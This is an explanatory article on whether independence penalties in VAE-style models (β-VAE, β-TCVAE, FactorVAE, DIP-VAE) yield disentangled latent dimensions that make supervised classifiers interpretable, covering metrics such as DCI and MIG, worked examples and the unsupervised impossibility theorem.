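# Disentangled latent representations and the interpretability of supervised classifiers

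## What disentanglement and interpretability mean for a classifier

A disentangled representation summarises an input as a short list of numbers, each of which responds to one property, such as an object's size or colour, and stays the same when other properties change. Researchers have pursued such representations for well over a decade, mostly in models that generate images, and several of their training methods work by making the numbers statistically independent of one another. Some hope that these methods will also improve interpretability, the degree to which a person can understand what a model does. If a classifier bases its decision on a few numbers, and each represents something a person can name, then a person should be able to inspect the decision.

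### The parts of the classifier

A classifier that labels photographs of apples "ripe" or "unripe" might use an encoder, a neural network that turns the thousands of pixel values in a photograph into five numbers. These numbers are the latent dimensions, and together they form the latent representation. A classification head, usually a much smaller network, turns them into a label. Ideally, the five dimensions would separately track the apple's size, colour, horizontal position and vertical position, and the brightness of the lighting. Properties like these, which differ between inputs and helped to generate them, are called factors of variation. Ordinary training on labels improves only the accuracy of the predicted labels and doesn't push the encoder to separate these factors, so information about colour may be spread over all five numbers.

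Some encoder-based classifiers also have a decoder, which rebuilds the photograph from the latent dimensions. An encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce their input form an autoencoder, which can be trained without labels. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each latent dimension, and the decoder rebuilds the input from a random draw from that distribution. Training keeps these distributions close to a fixed reference distribution, the prior. The prior is usually an independent bell curve for each latent dimension, so staying near it puts some pressure on the latent dimensions to be independent. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) introduced the β-VAE, which multiplies that pressure by a weight β greater than 1. Any training term that discourages dependence between latent dimensions is an independence penalty, and a developer can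 add one to a classifier with or without a decoder.

### The claim as a chain

The argument that an independence penalty makes a classifier easier to understand has four steps:

1. The penalty makes the latent dimensions statistically independent.
2. Independent latent dimensions match the factors of variation in the data.
3. People can recognise and name those factors.
4. The named factors explain the classifier's decision.

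Each step can fail while the others hold. The penalty competes with the other goals of training, so the latent dimensions may stay dependent. Even if they are independent, each may blend size with colour. A latent dimension may also match a factor that most people have no name for. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of an apple, which looks ripe because of biological processes that few non-experts understand, whereas "redness", which everyone understands, does not cause its appearance. Even if every dimension matches a factor people can name, the head may combine them in a way that nobody can follow. An experiment that measures only independence therefore does not test most of these steps.

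Researchers argued for separating the factors behind data to improve performance before they argued that it helps people. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, a review of deep learning, proposed that a good representation disentangles these factors, which in their view tend to change independently of one another. Since nobody can tell beforehand which factors a later task will need, they considered it safest to keep as many as possible and to keep them apart. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) adds that this would make a new supervised task much easier to learn, because the learner could quickly pick out the few relevant factors. Higgins and colleagues made interpretability a main aim, presenting the β-VAE as a way to discover "interpretable factorised latent representations" from raw images. They reasoned that if each factor had its own latent dimension,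 even a very simple linear classifier would work reliably, and they counted that simplicity as interpretability. They also conceded that alignment with factors intuitive to humans is "not guaranteed", though they found it to be very common in practice.

### Uncorrelated, independent, disentangled, axis-aligned

Writers on the subject sometimes slide between these four words, and much of the dispute turns on the differences.

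Two latent dimensions are uncorrelated if there is no straight-line trend between them. Principal components analysis (PCA), a classical method for compressing data, produces uncorrelated features by construction, but these features can still depend strongly on each other. Suppose one latent dimension measures how far a photograph's lighting is from normal, negative for dim and positive for bright, and another measures the same distance without the sign. If dim and bright photographs are equally common and equally extreme, the correlation is zero, even though the first dimension completely determines the second.

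If two latent dimensions are independent, knowing one gives no information about the other. The standard measure of dependence among latent dimensions is the total correlation, the divergence between their joint distribution and the product of their separate distributions. Despite its name, it covers every kind of dependence, and it is zero only if the dimensions are independent.

Unlike independence, disentanglement depends on how the latent dimensions relate to the underlying factors. Higgins and colleagues state that independent latent dimensions are not necessarily disentangled, since methods such as PCA and independent component analysis find independent directions that generally do not line up with the factors. For example, if size and colour vary independently and follow normal distributions of the same width, a latent dimension equal to their sum is independent of one equal to their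 difference, but each mixes size with colour. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* that no strong evidence then linked independent representations to disentangled ones, and they used their own experiments to argue for such a link.

The implication can also fail in the other direction. If the large apples in a collection tend to be red, because variety determines both size and colour, then latent dimensions that encode size and colour accurately will be correlated. Marconato and colleagues allow for this by defining disentanglement through interventions. Under their definition, the latent dimension for colour must not change when we hold colour fixed and intervene on everything else. A representation can therefore disentangle factors that are correlated in the data. An independence penalty still discourages the correlation, so for these apples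 it would work against encoding size and colour accurately.

Axis alignment means that each factor lies along a single latent dimension rather than a mixture of them. Some researchers call a representation disentangled if the factors occupy separate directions, whichever way those directions point. Under this looser definition, a disentangled representation can still mix factors within each latent dimension, as Hristov shows in *Disentanglement != Axis Alignment*. He trained a β-VAE with eight latent dimensions on pictures of a single ellipse that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. With β at 1, the square grid of positions reappeared intact in the two most informative latent dimensions, but over ten runs it was often rotated, so that each dimension mixed the two positions. With β at 10, the grid lined up with the latent dimensions more consistently. A rotated grid may work well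 for prediction, but it is of little use in an explanation that has to name each latent dimension, because each one combines horizontal and vertical position. The stricter definition, in which each latent dimension responds to one factor, requires axis alignment.

### An understandable representation and an understandable decision

If the apple classifier's latent dimensions do correspond to size, colour, position and lighting, a person can understand the representation. To understand the decision, they also need a head they can follow by hand, which in practice usually means a linear one. Suppose the score for "ripe" is 2.0 times the colour value plus 0.5 times the size value, with zero weight on the rest. For an apple with colour 1.2 and size −0.4, colour contributes 2.4 and size −0.2, so the explanation is that the apple counts as ripe because of its colour. Marconato and colleagues describe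 a list that pairs each concept's value with its weight as the common form of explanation in classifiers built on concepts, meaning properties that people can name. A deep network in place of the linear head doesn't provide such a list, however well disentangled the latent dimensions are.

The explanation also depends on each encoder output representing the property it is named after. Marconato and colleagues test this with an imagined game in which a person turns a knob that controls one property of the input, watches the latent dimensions, and tries to work out which one should be named after that property. The person succeeds when each latent dimension meets two conditions. It must respond to only one property, which Marconato and colleagues prove is equivalent to disentanglement, and it must rise or fall steadily as that property increases. Without the second condition, a latent dimension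 could depend on colour alone but represent green, then red, then yellow, then green again as its value grows. They therefore consider disentanglement insufficient for interpretability, because such a dimension would be disentangled but a person could not interpret it.

Even when the game succeeds, a latent dimension called "colour" may carry additional information that the head uses. This is known as concept leakage, and the weights are then a false explanation of the prediction. Whether a name is understandable also depends on the person reading it. Marconato and colleagues point out that "intraepithelial" may be an essential concept for a doctor and gibberish to the patient, so no property of the latent dimensions alone can determine whether an explanation is understandable.

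### Two scores for disentanglement

*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) notes that no single definition of disentanglement is widely accepted. Researchers have proposed many scores for it, two of which recur throughout the literature.

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, introduced the DCI scores, named for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The procedure starts by training a predictor for each known factor that takes the latent dimensions as input. From the predictors one reads off the importance *R<sub>ij</sub>* of latent dimension *i* for factor *j*. Dividing each latent dimension's importances by their sum gives proportions *P<sub>ij</sub>*, and with *K* factors the score for latent dimension *i* is one minus the entropy of its proportions:

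$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\,\log_K P_{ij}$$

A latent dimension that matters for only one factor scores 1, and one that matters equally for all factors scores 0. The DCI disentanglement score is the average of these scores, weighted by each dimension's share of the total importance, so unused dimensions hardly count. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor and measures how far a single latent dimension captures it. Informativeness is the predictors' accuracy.

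In an example with two latent dimensions and two factors, size and colour, the first dimension has importance 0.9 for size and 0.1 for colour. The entropy of (0.9, 0.1), with logarithms to base 2, is 0.47, so the dimension's score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The second dimension has importances 0.2 and 0.8, which give an entropy of 0.72 and a score of 0.28. Both dimensions have the same total importance, so the overall score is the average of the two, 0.40. The scale is harsh, since the first dimension scores only 0.53 with nine tenths of its importance on one factor.

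A representation's disentanglement score depends on the predictor used to compute it. On rendered images of a teapot with five known factors, Eastwood and Williams found that the latent dimensions of a β-VAE scored 0.66 with a sparse linear predictor and 0.90 with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. PCA features scored only 0.29 and 0.50, even though they are uncorrelated. A representation can also score low while keeping all the information about the factors. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues describe a linear mixture in which every latent dimension holds the same amount of information about every factor. The mixture has a disentanglement score of 0, yet a linear predictor recovers all the factors from it perfectly. A classifier could reach full accuracy on such a representation even though no dimension could be named after a single factor.

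The mutual information gap (MIG), which comes from Chen and colleagues, needs no trained predictor. The mutual information *I*(*z*; *v*) between a latent dimension *z* and a factor *v* is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. For each factor one finds the latent dimension with the most mutual information, *z*<sub>(1)</sub>, and the runner-up, *z*<sub>(2)</sub>, and divides the difference by the factor's entropy *H*:

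$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{(1)};v_k)-I(z_{(2)};v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

If size takes four equally likely values, its entropy is 2 bits. If the most informative latent dimension supplies 1.6 bits about size and the second supplies 0.4, the gap is (1.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.6. If a rotation has shared the information equally between them, the gap is 0. Chen and colleagues chose to use the difference partly to penalise such cases.

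MIG is calculated for each factor, whereas the DCI disentanglement score is calculated for each latent dimension, and the two can disagree badly. *FAVAE* (2019), a paper on sequence data, reports that in its simple test data a large β could gather all the factors into one latent dimension, and MIG would then be high. The DCI score for a latent dimension that is equally important for predicting every factor would be 0. MIG also depends on which encoder output is used. In *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026), it is lower for randomly sampled latent values than for their means because sampling adds noise.

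Both scores require a list of the true factors and their values for every input. Nobody has such a list for ordinary photographs of apples, so much of the evidence comes from synthetic images such as dSprites, a collection of simple figures that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. When the true factors are unknown, researchers have to choose substitutes. In *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) grouped the 100 most popular item tags in three of their datasets into 20 clusters and treated those as the factors. The resulting score is only as meaningful as the clusters. Neither score involves the classification head, so both describe the representation rather than the classifier's decisions.

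### Latent traversals

When the factors are unknown, researchers usually assess disentanglement by inspecting images from a latent traversal. A traversal starts from one input's latent representation, varies a single dimension while holding the others fixed, and decodes each step into an image. A person then judges what changes across the images. On photographs of celebrities' faces, Higgins and colleagues found that a traversal in their β-VAE could turn the head and leave the rest of the image largely unchanged, while in a plain VAE the turn came with changes in emotion, glasses and gender.

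Traversals can make a representation look entangled when its factors are only rotated relative to the latent axes. In Hristov's unaligned runs, every traversal along a latent axis moved the ellipse diagonally, but traversals along the rotated directions changed one position coordinate at a time. Traversals also show each latent dimension in isolation. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, argue that people understand a model better when they can see its dimensions interact. They gave participants controls for changing all the dimensions, and the image updated immediately.

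The main difficulty with using traversals to interpret a classifier is that they show how the decoder behaves. A traversal shows what the decoder draws when the third latent dimension rises, but not what else in a new photograph would make the encoder raise that dimension, or how much weight the head gives it. A classifier without a decoder has no traversals. Its developers can still collect the inputs that produce the highest and lowest values of each latent dimension and guess what they have in common, but this guess is less reliable because real photographs differ in many ways at once.

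## How the penalties work and where they enter a classifier

Most methods for making latent dimensions independent change the objective that a VAE maximises. They were designed for models that learn without labels, so using one in a classifier means combining its independence penalty with a term for predicting labels. How the two are combined determines what a person can inspect after training.

### From the VAE to the β-VAE

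For each input *x*, the encoder outputs a distribution *q*(*z*|*x*) over the latent representation *z*, and the decoder gives the probability *p*(*x*|*z*) of the input given the latents. Training a VAE maximises the following quantity, averaged over the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The reconstruction term on the left is high when the decoder can rebuild the input from a random draw of the latents. The term on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the encoder's distribution from the prior *p*(*z*). It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities under the two distributions, and it is zero only if they are identical.

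With a standard normal prior, a latent dimension with mean μ and variance σ² contributes ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1) to the KL divergence. If the encoder gives an apple's colour dimension a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the contribution is 1.04 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). To reduce the contribution to zero, the encoder would have to output mean 0 and variance 1 for every apple, and the dimension would then carry no information about colour. The KL term therefore penalizes the encoder for storing information about the input in the latent dimensions.

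Higgins and colleagues derived the β-VAE by asking for the best reconstruction subject to a fixed limit on the KL divergence. The standard treatment of such problems replaces the limit with a price β per unit of divergence, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE. The hypothesis behind β-VAE was that a tight limit on latent capacity forces the encoder to find the most efficient code for the data, and that an efficient code will keep any independent factors of variation apart.

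It isn't obvious from this formula why β should affect dependence between latent dimensions. For any single apple, the latent dimensions are independent by design, because the encoder outputs a separate mean and spread for each. Dependence appears only across the collection, for instance when apples with high colour values also tend to have high size values.

### The three parts of the KL term

The relevant distribution for the whole collection is *q*(*z*), the average of *q*(*z*|*x*) over all inputs. Chen and colleagues showed that the averaged KL term contains the total correlation of *q*(*z*). To derive this, take the log ratio inside the KL divergence and multiply and divide it by *q*(*z*) and by the product of the separate distributions *q*(*z*<sub>j</sub>). Since the prior is itself a product over dimensions, the ratio splits into three:

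$$\log\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z)} = \log\frac{q(z|x)}{q(z)} + \log\frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)} + \sum_j \log\frac{q(z_j)}{p(z_j)}$$

Averaging over inputs and latents then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = I(x;z) + \mathrm{TC}(z) + \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

*I*(*x*; *z*) is the mutual information between inputs and latents, which measures how much the representation reveals about which input produced it. TC(*z*) is the total correlation. The final sum measures how far each latent dimension, taken by itself, departs from its prior.

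Raising β penalises all three more heavily, so the β-VAE penalises more than correlation. Training can reduce the KL term by making colour and size independent in the latents, but also by discarding the brightness of the lighting. Kim and Mnih, in *Disentangling by Factorising*, traced the method's blurry reconstructions to the penalty on mutual information. They argued that a moderate increase in β improves disentanglement but makes reconstruction somewhat worse, and that a large increase leaves so little information in the latents that disentanglement suffers too.

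Chen and colleagues attributed the β-VAE's success to the total correlation part of its penalty. To check this, they weighted each part separately. Removing the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference to their results, and tuning the weight on total correlation helped most. They tested representations of synthetic images, using models without a classification head.

### Penalising covariance

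To penalise only dependence, one has to measure it during training, and *q*(*z*) is an average over the entire training set, which is too expensive to compute at every step. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, avoided the problem by looking only at covariances. Their method, the DIP-VAE, rests on an identity for the covariance of the sampled latents:

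$$\mathrm{Cov}[z] = \mathbb{E}_x[\Sigma(x)] + \mathrm{Cov}_x[\mu(x)]$$

Here μ(*x*) and Σ(*x*) are the mean and covariance that the encoder outputs for input *x*. Since Σ(*x*) is diagonal, any covariance between two different latent dimensions comes from their means.

At each training step, the method encodes a minibatch (a small random batch of inputs), computes the covariance matrix of the latents, and adds the squares of the off-diagonal entries to the loss. Training could shrink those entries by moving all the means towards zero, so Kumar and colleagues added a second penalty that pulls each diagonal entry towards 1. The variant DIP-VAE-I applies both penalties to the encoder means, while DIP-VAE-II applies them to the sampled latents, which include the encoder's noise.

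If the latents follow a joint normal distribution, removing the covariance removes all the dependence. For two such dimensions with correlation ρ, the total correlation is

$$\mathrm{TC} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$$

This is the two-dimensional case of a formula that *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses for normal distributions with any number of dimensions. With ρ = 0.8, 1 − ρ² is 0.36 and the total correlation is 0.51 nats. With ρ = 0.3, the total correlation is only 0.05 nats, so it can look negligible even when a statistician would notice the correlation between the two variables.

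If the variables are not jointly normal, their covariance can be zero even when they are dependent, as with the lighting values measured with and without their sign. The same happens if *z*₁ is symmetric about zero and *z*₂ = *z*₁². The covariance is then E[*z*₁³] − E[*z*₁]E[*z*₁²], and both terms are zero by symmetry, so a covariance penalty would also be zero. But if *z*₁ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, the total correlation is 0.64 nats, more than for the normal pair with a correlation of 0.8.

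Cheng and colleagues found a similar case in practice when they trained a DIP-VAE-I on 3D Shapes, a collection of rendered images of an object in a room. Two of the model's latent dimensions encoded wall colour, each covering a different range of hues. A scatter plot of the two was roughly symmetric around its centre, so their correlation was close to zero, but they were plainly dependent. A classifier that used wall colour would have to combine both dimensions, and an explanation that named only one would be incomplete.

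### Estimating total correlation

Two methods penalise total correlation directly. Both keep the ordinary VAE objective, with its KL term at weight 1, and add an extra penalty on total correlation, which they estimate in different ways.

Chen and colleagues' method, the β-TCVAE, estimates *q*(*z*) from the minibatch. The difficulty is that a latent value drawn from one apple's distribution has high probability under that distribution and almost none under those of most other apples. An average over randomly chosen apples would usually leave out the apple that matters, and the estimate would be too low. They therefore always include the source input and adjust the weighting for the size of the whole collection. With *M* inputs in the minibatch and *N* in the training set, the estimate is

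$$\log q(z) \approx \log\Big(\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{M} q(z|x_j)\Big)$$

The same calculation for each latent dimension gives each log *q*(*z*<sub>j</sub>). Subtracting their sum from log *q*(*z*) and averaging the result gives the total correlation. The procedure needs no extra network or settings, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is biased.

Cheng and colleagues measured the error on simulated normal latents whose true total correlation they could calculate. This estimator generally gave values that were too low. A related one, also from Chen and colleagues, was fairly accurate with fewer than four dimensions but gave values that were too high with more, especially when the true value was small. Cheng and colleagues also showed that the estimates fall when a latent dimension stops varying, so training may reduce the estimated penalty just by switching off dimensions.

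Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE uses a second neural network, the discriminator, and each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder turns a batch of inputs into sampled latents.
2. The program copies the batch and shuffles each latent dimension separately across it, so that one apple's colour value may end up beside another's size value. Each dimension keeps its own distribution, but any dependence between dimensions disappears.
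3. The discriminator learns to tell real combinations from shuffled ones, and outputs the probability *D*(*z*) that a given combination is real.
4. The average of ln(*D*/(1 − *D*)) over the real combinations serves as the estimate of total correlation, and the VAE trains against it as a penalty.

If the latent dimensions are independent, shuffling leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the best possible discriminator *D* outputs 0.5 everywhere and the estimate is zero. A combination to which *D* assigns a 0.9 probability of being real contributes 2.2 nats.

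The estimate depends on how good the discriminator is. Kim and Mnih used a network of six layers with 1,000 units each and updated it five times for every update of the VAE, though smaller networks also worked. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the discriminator consistently underestimates the true value. A low estimate during training is therefore weak evidence of independence.

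*Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), the full version of Kim and Mnih's paper, adds that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for meaningful disentangling. It is necessary only when the factors are independent, and Kim and Mnih restrict their definition of disentanglement to synthetic data with independent factors.

### The loss for a classifier

A classifier with a decoder adds one more term, the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the head assigns to the correct label. Written as a loss to minimise, the joint objective is

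$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{penalty}}$$

In a β-VAE classifier, the penalty is the KL term and λ is β. In the other methods, the penalty is the covariance or total correlation term, and the loss also includes the ordinary KL term.

The cross-entropy rewards latents that separate ripe from unripe apples and does not otherwise constrain them. Reconstruction rewards encoding whatever changes many pixels, so it favours the apple's position and the lighting, which have nothing to do with ripeness, over a small bruise that might matter a great deal. The penalty pushes the latents towards independence and, if it is the KL term, also towards discarding information.

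The cross-entropy can also work directly against independence. Suppose ripe apples average +1 on two latent dimensions and unripe apples average −1, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class and no dependence within either class. If half the apples are ripe, the two dimensions have a correlation of 0.5 across all the apples because both track the label. An independence penalty would push the encoder to move the shared evidence about ripeness into one dimension. This would make the dimensions more independent, but one of them might then mean little more than "ripe" and so not explain much.

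The balance between the terms depends on their scale. Reconstruction loss is usually summed over thousands of pixel values, while each image has only one label. That is probably why Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *Learning Invariances for Interpretability using Supervised VAE*, needed large values of α. They used 60 and 6,000 for handwritten digits, and 6,000 and 12,000 for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories.

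### Joint training, a frozen encoder, or no decoder

In joint training, the encoder, decoder and head learn together from the full loss. In *Impact of Disentanglement on Pruning Neural Networks*, Shneider, Rostami and colleagues (2023) trained a β-VAE with a classification head this way for 30 epochs, or passes through the data, then removed the decoder and trained for two more. Developers can keep a copy of the decoder to inspect the model, but any training after its removal can change what the latent dimensions encode.

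With the decoder in place, a person can use latent traversals to see what each dimension changes in the image, and the head's weights to see how much that dimension affects the prediction. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez let the head use only some of the latent dimensions, while the decoder used all of them. Changing only the dimensions hidden from the head and decoding the result should produce images that keep their label. For a handwritten 3, the widths of the upper and lower strokes changed, which suggests that the classifier mostly ignores them. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also fed the new images back through the encoder and head to see whether the predicted label stayed the same, which tests the classifier as well as the decoder.

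A developer can instead train a VAE without labels, freeze the encoder, and fit a head on its latents. Locatello and colleagues did this for thousands of models, using logistic regression and boosted decision trees as heads and the known factors as labels. Because the labels never influence the encoder, a person can interpret the latent dimensions once and use that interpretation with different heads. If the head is linear, they can also inspect its weights.

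A frozen encoder may have discarded information that the label depends on. Locatello and colleagues trained VAEs on a version of dSprites whose backgrounds came from Munch's *The Scream*, and the reconstructions lost the shape of the figure. A classifier head predicting shape from those latents would probably have had little information to use, whatever its design.

The third arrangement has no decoder to reconstruct the input. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers to minimize the cross-entropy plus β times the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and a standard normal distribution. (They call the classification head a "decoder", but it outputs labels.) They wanted to keep as much information about the label and as little about the input as possible, which they expected to reduce overfitting. They were not aiming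 for independence, but the KL term splits the same way here, so the variational information bottleneck also puts some pressure on total correlation.

Values of β do not carry over from a β-VAE to this kind of classifier. The latents can't contain more information about the label than about the image they came from. At β = 1, every nat of information about the label therefore adds at least as much to the penalty as it removes from the cross-entropy, so using the image can't lower the total loss. Alemi and colleagues got their best results on handwritten digits with β between 0.001 and 0.01. Above 0.01 the error rate rose sharply, because the latents then held less than the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits.

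Without traversals, a person has to interpret a dimension from the weights of a linear head and the inputs that give extreme values on that dimension. Alemi and colleagues also trained a version with two latent dimensions and plotted 1,000 test images as ellipses over a background showing the head's uncertainty. The plot shows which digits the classifier places close together and where it is unsure, but it doesn't show what either dimension represents.

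### Settings that change the result

**Number of latent dimensions.** Locatello and colleagues gave every model ten latent dimensions, the usual choice in this literature, although dSprites has only five factors. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) reports that FactorVAE keeps a fixed number of informative dimensions and turns the rest into noise. DIP-VAE-I requires the mean of every dimension to vary, so it may split one factor across several dimensions. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend DIP-VAE-II when there are more dimensions than factors, because it lets a dimension reach the required variance through noise alone. A noisy dimension does no harm to an explanation if the classifier head does not use it, whereas a split factor gives the reader several entries for one property.

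**Penalty weight.** No formula gives the right weight in advance. Higgins and colleagues used β = 5 for images of chairs, 20 for rendered faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. They suggest choosing the weight with a disentanglement score, which requires some labelled factors, or by looking at traversals. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) still varied the weight by dataset, running DIP-VAE-II with an off-diagonal weight of 0.01 on football statistics and 5 on gene-expression data. Too high a weight can remove the information the latents carry about the input. In Shneider and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR10, the classifier did no better than guessing at β = 10.

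**Warm-up.** Some methods change the penalty during training. AnnealedVAE, for example, penalises the distance between the KL divergence and a target *C* that starts at zero and rises. The encoder can transmit very little at first, so it should begin with the factor that most improves reconstruction and add others as the target rises. In a joint classifier, the cross-entropy would also influence that order. Locatello and colleagues found AnnealedVAE much more sensitive to its penalty weight than the other methods they compared.

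**Sampled or mean latents.** During training, the decoder receives random samples from the encoder's distribution. After training, most people use the mean of that distribution as the representation, and a classifier head fitted on a frozen encoder usually takes the means as input. But most of the penalties apply to the sampled latents, and the means can be correlated even when the samples are independent.

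Cheng and colleagues give an example with two latent dimensions. The mean of the second is always one tenth of the mean of the first, so the means are perfectly correlated and their total correlation is infinite. The encoder adds noise with variance 0.01 to the first dimension and variance 1 to the second. Because the noise in the second dimension is much larger than the variation in its mean, the correlation between the sampled values is only about 0.1. This corresponds to a total correlation of 0.005 nats, so a penalty on the samples would barely penalize the dependence between the means.

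Suppose a linear head takes the means as input. It gives the same scores with a weight of 2 on the first dimension alone, a weight of 20 on the second alone, or weights of 1 on the first and 10 on the second. An explanation that lists weights and values could therefore attribute the same decision to either dimension. If the head trains on sampled latents instead, the noise makes the second dimension nearly useless, and the weight moves to the first.

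The discrepancy is common in trained models. Locatello and colleagues encoded 10,000 images with each of their models and calculated the total correlation of a normal distribution fitted to the latents. As the penalty grew stronger in the β-VAE and β-TCVAE, the total correlation of the samples fell while that of the means rose substantially. In an earlier version of the study, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), DIP-VAE-I was the only exception, which is unsurprising because it penalises the covariance of the means directly. A fitted normal distribution captures only correlation, so this measure would have missed the dependence between the two wall-colour dimensions.

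Researchers disagree about which version to examine. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* holds that correlations between the means do not correctly describe independence in FactorVAE and the β-VAE. That is reasonable for judging whether the penalty did what it was designed to do. But when a classifier's head takes the means as input, the correlations between the means are the ones that affect the explanation.

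One way to narrow the gap is to penalize the encoder's noise, which keeps the samples close to the means. When Cheng and colleagues did this, the two total correlations nearly coincided. Another way is to have the head use samples at prediction time as well. Alemi and colleagues found that averaging predictions over twelve samples, rather than using one, helped at intermediate values of β. However, the averaged prediction no longer comes from one set of latent values, so a person can't reproduce it by multiplying each value by its weight.

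## What theory says about independence and meaning

Theory shows fairly clearly that independence alone does not guarantee that latent dimensions match the factors of variation. Even if an independence penalty made the apple classifier's dimensions exactly independent, the second step in the case for the penalty, that independent dimensions match the factors, would still need support from the model's design, the data or the labels.

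### Rotating an independent code

The sum and difference of size and colour, which can be independent although each mixes the two, are one case of a rotation. In general, let *c* and *s* be independent latent dimensions for colour and size, each with a standard normal distribution. Turning the axes through an angle θ gives two new dimensions:

$$c' = c\cos\theta + s\sin\theta, \qquad s' = -c\sin\theta + s\cos\theta$$

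Each rotated variable has variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, and their covariance is −cos θ sin θ + sin θ cos θ = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the total correlation is zero at every angle. The distribution is isotropic, with the same spread in every direction, so the original axes cannot be identified from it.

A linear head can compensate for the rotation exactly. The apple with colour 1.2 and size −0.4 scored 2.2 for "ripe", almost entirely because of its colour. After a rotation of 45°, its latent values are 0.57 and −1.13, the matching weights are 1.77 and −1.06, and the contributions are 1.0 and 1.2. The score is still 2.2, but it is now explained by two similar contributions from quantities with no name. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, prove more generally that a linear head fitted by maximum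 likelihood, without further constraints, makes the same predictions from any invertible linear mixture of the latents. Its accuracy therefore can't be used to tell whether the latents are mixed.

If the latents are rotated, a decoder can also compensate by rotating them back before it generates the image. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, give an example with three properties of a face. Their rotation makes the first latent dimension equal to 0.75 times the angle of the head, plus 0.25 times skin brightness, plus 0.61 times hair length. Reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but the individual dimensions have lost their meaning.

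### The impossibility theorem

Choosing a distribution less symmetric than the normal removes the ambiguity for linear functions, but not for nonlinear ones such as encoders. If two independent latents are uniform, for example, their values fill a square, and a rotation of 45° turns the square into a diamond whose coordinates depend on each other. Independent component analysis uses such differences to recover independent, non-normal sources from a linear mixture.

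Suppose the colour and size of apples are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. We can convert each value to the point on a standard normal distribution with the same percentile, rotate the pair by 45°, and convert the results back to percentiles. An apple with colour 0.9 and size 0.5 gets the new values 0.82 and 0.18. If its size rises to 0.7 and its colour stays the same, both new values change, to 0.90 and 0.30. Across all apples, the new dimensions are still independent and uniform.

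*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* proves that for every latent distribution with at least two dimensions and a density of the form *p*(*z*) = ∏ *p*(*z*<sub>i</sub>), there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* from the latent space to itself such that *f*(*z*) has the same distribution as *z*, but every component of *f*(*z*) depends on every component of *z* almost everywhere. A generator that first undoes *f* produces the same images from *f*(*z*) as the original generator does from *z*. Someone who sees only the images can't tell which generator made them, and a representation that is disentangled for one is entangled for the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinitely many images.

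The theorem assumes that the true factors are independent and that the learner has neither their values nor any labels. It places no restriction on the process that generates the images. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove one. They stress that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because real generating processes have structure that a method could exploit. Such a method must be biased towards particular solutions, and those solutions must be right for the data.

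A classifier is trained with labels, so the theorem doesn't apply to it as stated. But labels help only if the head is restricted. A head that can compute any function can undo *f* just as the generator does, and the two models then agree on every image and every label. A linear head can't undo most of these functions, but it can still undo rotations.

### Why a β-VAE often finds the axes anyway

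β-VAEs do often line up their dimensions with recognisable factors, and two analyses together explain much of this. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, accept the impossibility theorem but argue that it leaves out the noise that the encoder adds during training. Because the decoder works from a random draw, it can reconstruct well only if neighbouring latent values belong to similar images. A function *f* that scatters similar apples across the latent space would make reconstruction worse, so training favours smoother codes. Rotations are the exception when the prior is an isotropic normal distribution, because they leave all distances unchanged.

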